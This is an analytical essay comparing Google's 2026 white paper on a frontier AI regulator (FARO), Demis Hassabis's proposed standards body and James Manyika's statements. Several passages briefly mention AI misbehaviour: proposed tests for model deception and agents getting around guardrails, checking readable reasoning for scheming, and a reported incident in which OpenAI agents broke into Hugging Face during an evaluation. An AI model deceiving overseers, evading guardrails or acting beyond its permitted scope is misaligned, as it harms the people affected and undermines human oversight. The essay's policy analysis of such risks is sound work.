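Walker presented Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) on 25 June. Google lists no authors but acknowledges drawing on governance work by Google DeepMind. Google wants a new national body to set safety standards for frontier models, and it wants the government to use existing laws for less capable AI, amending them where they fall short. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called this a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation.

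Google calls the proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. AI companies would pay for it and a federal agency would supervise it, possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department. One of the main models for it is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. A FARO could pay market salaries, which would help it hire people who understand the technology, and its staff could have security clearances. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google doesn't specify the proportions.

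A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggests starting with a threshold other regulations already use, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and quickly replacing it with a standard based on what a model can do. That standard would cover whether the model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

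Oversight would tighten over time. At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework, as Google DeepMind already does, and independent auditors would check each year that the developer had followed it. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework and tested the model appropriately. It would also give the US government early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas sensitive for national security. Later, once the FARO had its own technical standards, auditors could examine the models themselves.

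The early audits would be limited. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could respond to problems before the report became final. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Secrecy makes more sense for a security flaw that attackers could use than for a finding about governance. For example, an auditor might learn which Google executive accepts the remaining risk of a Gemini model without the public finding out.

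It is also unclear whether a developer could refuse an audit. Walker calls the audits "voluntary" in his post. But Google says in the paper that a FARO could ensure that companies take part, and the regulators it cites as models can compel their members. Perhaps Walker meant only the period before a FARO exists, when developers could choose to hire auditors. A lawmaker who read only his post would expect a weaker scheme than the one in the paper.

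The layer below the frontier covers most of what people use AI for today. Google argues that anything illegal without AI is illegal with it, so the law should regulate what AI systems produce rather than the science behind them. It still wants new federal rules requiring chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not people, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and respond to questions about self-harm by pausing and showing crisis resources. These child safety rules would constrain Google as well as its competitors. Google also wants companies to be required to watermark AI-generated media, and gives its own SynthID as an example. It reads current copyright law as treating training on public web data as fair use and wants the law to stay that way, which would mainly save it money.

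*Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) criticizes the plan for limiting which harms count, and the plan's two layers do have that effect. A chatbot can run on a frontier model, but Google treats the harm it does to a user as a consumer safety matter, outside the FARO's remit. The AI responsibility team works on both layers, but the FARO would set standards only for the team's CBRN testing.

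### Lobbying and specific bills

Google must report its federal lobbying to Congress every quarter. These reports give total spending and the subjects and bills that its lobbyists raised, but Google does not have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill, or how much it spent on each one. Letters and public endorsements are better evidence of its position on an AI bill.

The white paper contains one clear example of Google's general statement agreeing with its position on a bill. Google says it has supported a national standard against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, and links to YouTube's endorsement of the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on the subject.

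Google says it has supported state legislation on frontier models that requires safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, but it does not name a bill. It objected to California's SB 1047 in a letter to the bill's author. That 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and, from 2026, to undergo annual independent audits and publish redacted reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

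SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut a model down, and let the state's attorney general sue them over severe harm. Google could object to those parts and still favour audits without contradicting itself. But the audits it now proposes would be confidential, and the auditors would report to a body with industry representatives on its board.

In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. The later white paper is milder, saying the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on matters important to national security. The practical aim may be much the same, because a working federal regulator would give Congress a good reason to override the states.

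### Hassabis's plan

On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would also be modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by industry. He wrote that advances at the frontier were outpacing people's understanding of the technology, and that competition was leaving too little time to deal with the risks.

At first, developers would voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories and update its tests perhaps every quarter. Eventually it would write tests that developers had not seen, so they could not tune their models to pass.

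The tests would cover cyberattacks and biological threats, as a FARO's standards would. Hassabis also wants to test for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents to get around safety guardrails. If the dangers grew serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading labs. Walker's paper mentions neither deception nor a slowdown.

Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the watchdog's board and the body to start work before the end of the year. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials. People in Washington therefore heard a stronger proposal from the head of Google DeepMind than the one Walker published for the company.

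Events in June probably influenced the timing of both plans. The US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis told Axios this was "a bit of a wake-up call". Any company about to release a frontier model would have reason to prefer a permanent body with known rules.

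Google DeepMind has its own policy staff under Owen Larter, as well as a global affairs executive, Tom Lue, so Hassabis did not need Walker's division to develop a proposal. Google has not explained how the two groups coordinated. They very likely did to some extent, because the plans came out within three weeks of each other and are based on the same unusual model. As chair, Hassabis can keep promoting his version, since AGI strategy is still part of his job, but Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab that would have to submit its models.

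### The DeepMind Institute

Hassabis first published his essay on X, and the DeepMind Institute republished it at the institute's launch on 16 September. According to Curi, the institute's directors wrote that reaching a consensus on AGI would take broad intellectual debate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the directors named cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, and loss of control over self-improving systems as a future one.

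In the other first essays, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI, and Stephen Cave wrote about the kind of society people should want AGI to bring about. Rohin Shah and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan also argued for keeping models' written reasoning readable so that people can check it for scheming and deception. Hassabis's plan includes readable reasoning among the practices a regulator's assessments should ensure, but Google's white paper does not mention it.

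The DeepMind Institute website carries a disclaimer that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view". This lets Google's researchers propose stricter rules than the company supports. According to Constantin, for example, Legg told the Financial Times at the launch that a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". The disclaimer also means lawmakers cannot hold Google to anything in Hassabis's essay, even though he was running its AI lab when he wrote it.

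### Manyika's interview and advisory posts

In October Manyika told Bloomberg that AI was "too important not to regulate". The phrase is a company line, and a longer version in the white paper adds "and too important not to regulate well". According to Kanchwala's account of the interview, Manyika described oversight as a responsibility shared by industry, government and society. He said that any existential risk had to be taken seriously and that the development of capabilities "should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities". He did not say which body should regulate AI or what powers it should have.

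At the institute's launch, he told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because people everywhere would use the technology.

That view fits his work for the United Nations. Manyika and Carme Artigas of Spain co-chaired the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which began work in October 2023 and delivered its final report in September 2024. The body recommended an international scientific panel and regular policy talks between governments, but did not recommend a new international agency to regulate AI. Manyika was also vice-chair of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advised the US president, and he took on both posts while working for Google.

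The members of the UN body served in a personal capacity and stated in their report that their employers did not necessarily endorse it. This arrangement kept Google from being bound by the recommendations, but it did less to limit Google's influence on them, since Manyika was helping to write advice on governing an industry in which he was a senior executive.

### Governing many agents at once

Bratton and colleagues, with whom Manyika wrote the institute's essay of 24 September, describe a kind of system that neither plan fits well. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's commentary, quotes the main steps of their argument. They observe that the best AI agents already divide work among several models. What looks like one agent is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools that keeps changing with the task. A well-organised group can often outperform a single, nominally smarter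 model, so much of the group's intelligence lies in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" that connect its parts. Governing such a system therefore means governing those connections as well as the models.

Bratton and Agüera y Arcas had already written about this in March with the sociologist James Evans. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans et al., 2026) rejects the idea of AGI as one giant mind. According to a blog summary by Bownds (2026), the paper proposes "institutional alignment", which means giving agents lasting roles and procedures that check one another. The comparison is with a courtroom, where judge, lawyers and jury each have a defined part and the losing side can appeal. Manyika was not an author of the March paper, so its proposals are not evidence of what he thinks.

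By this argument, Walker's and Hassabis's plans both have a gap, because they assess models one at a time to determine what to regulate. If a company connected many models that each fell below the frontier threshold, the combined system might be able to carry out a serious cyberattack even though none of the models had needed a review. Hassabis's tests of agents would catch some of these cases, but only for frontier models. A FARO could close the gap by applying its capability standard to whole systems. Neely adds that the company should name one person accountable for the whole system, a rule that would be simple to add to either plan.

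In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed how Google's proposal related to the incident in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* recorded before METR published its findings. Both Google plans rely mainly on checks before a model's release, but these agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. Both plans ask developers for good internal security, and Google's proposal also asks for incident response plans, but neither would have an outsider check a model before such an evaluation began.

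### Comparing the positions

The table compares the white paper, Hassabis's essay and interview, and Manyika's statements.

| Question | Global Affairs | Hassabis | Manyika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should regulate? | Industry-funded body under a federal agency, with a mixed board | Similar body, with a majority-independent board | Industry, government and society, across borders |
| Which systems? | Frontier models; existing law, with amendments, for the rest | Frontier models from any country, open or closed; others exempt | AI in general; the co-written essay adds networks of agents and people |
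| What testing? | Yearly audits of procedures at first, later of models | Review up to 30 days before release, later a compulsory pass | No specific proposal reported |
| What disclosure? | Published frameworks and incident reporting; audit reports confidential | Published model cards; regulator sees models before release | No specific proposal reported |

Manyika and Walker differ mostly because they address different audiences. Walker was writing for American lawmakers, and a promise of US leadership is a sensible way to interest them. Manyika often speaks to an international public. But they also disagree somewhat on substance. Google hopes that other governments will automatically accept any model the FARO has verified, which would let an American body set the standard for everyone. That is hard to reconcile with Manyika's remark about safety unless other countries also had a say in the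 standard. Hassabis takes a position between theirs, proposing a body that starts in the United States and leads to shared international rules.

The differences between Walker and Hassabis are more substantial. A regulator that can keep a model off the market for failing a test has more power than one that receives an annual report on procedures. This difference would shrink if the FARO later required audits of the models themselves, but Google sets no date for that. An independent majority on the board would make it harder for AI companies to delay this requirement. A coordinated slowdown could cost Google a lot of money, which may be why only Hassabis's personal plan includes one.

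The white paper may leave out deception and loss of control because its audience is lawmakers, who already understand cyberattacks and weapons as threats to national security. But Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers loss of control, so Google evidently thinks the risk is worth testing for. Under the white paper's plan, an auditor could check whether Google had followed its own rules on loss of control, but the FARO's benchmarks would not cover the risk, and Google would still decide how much of it to accept.
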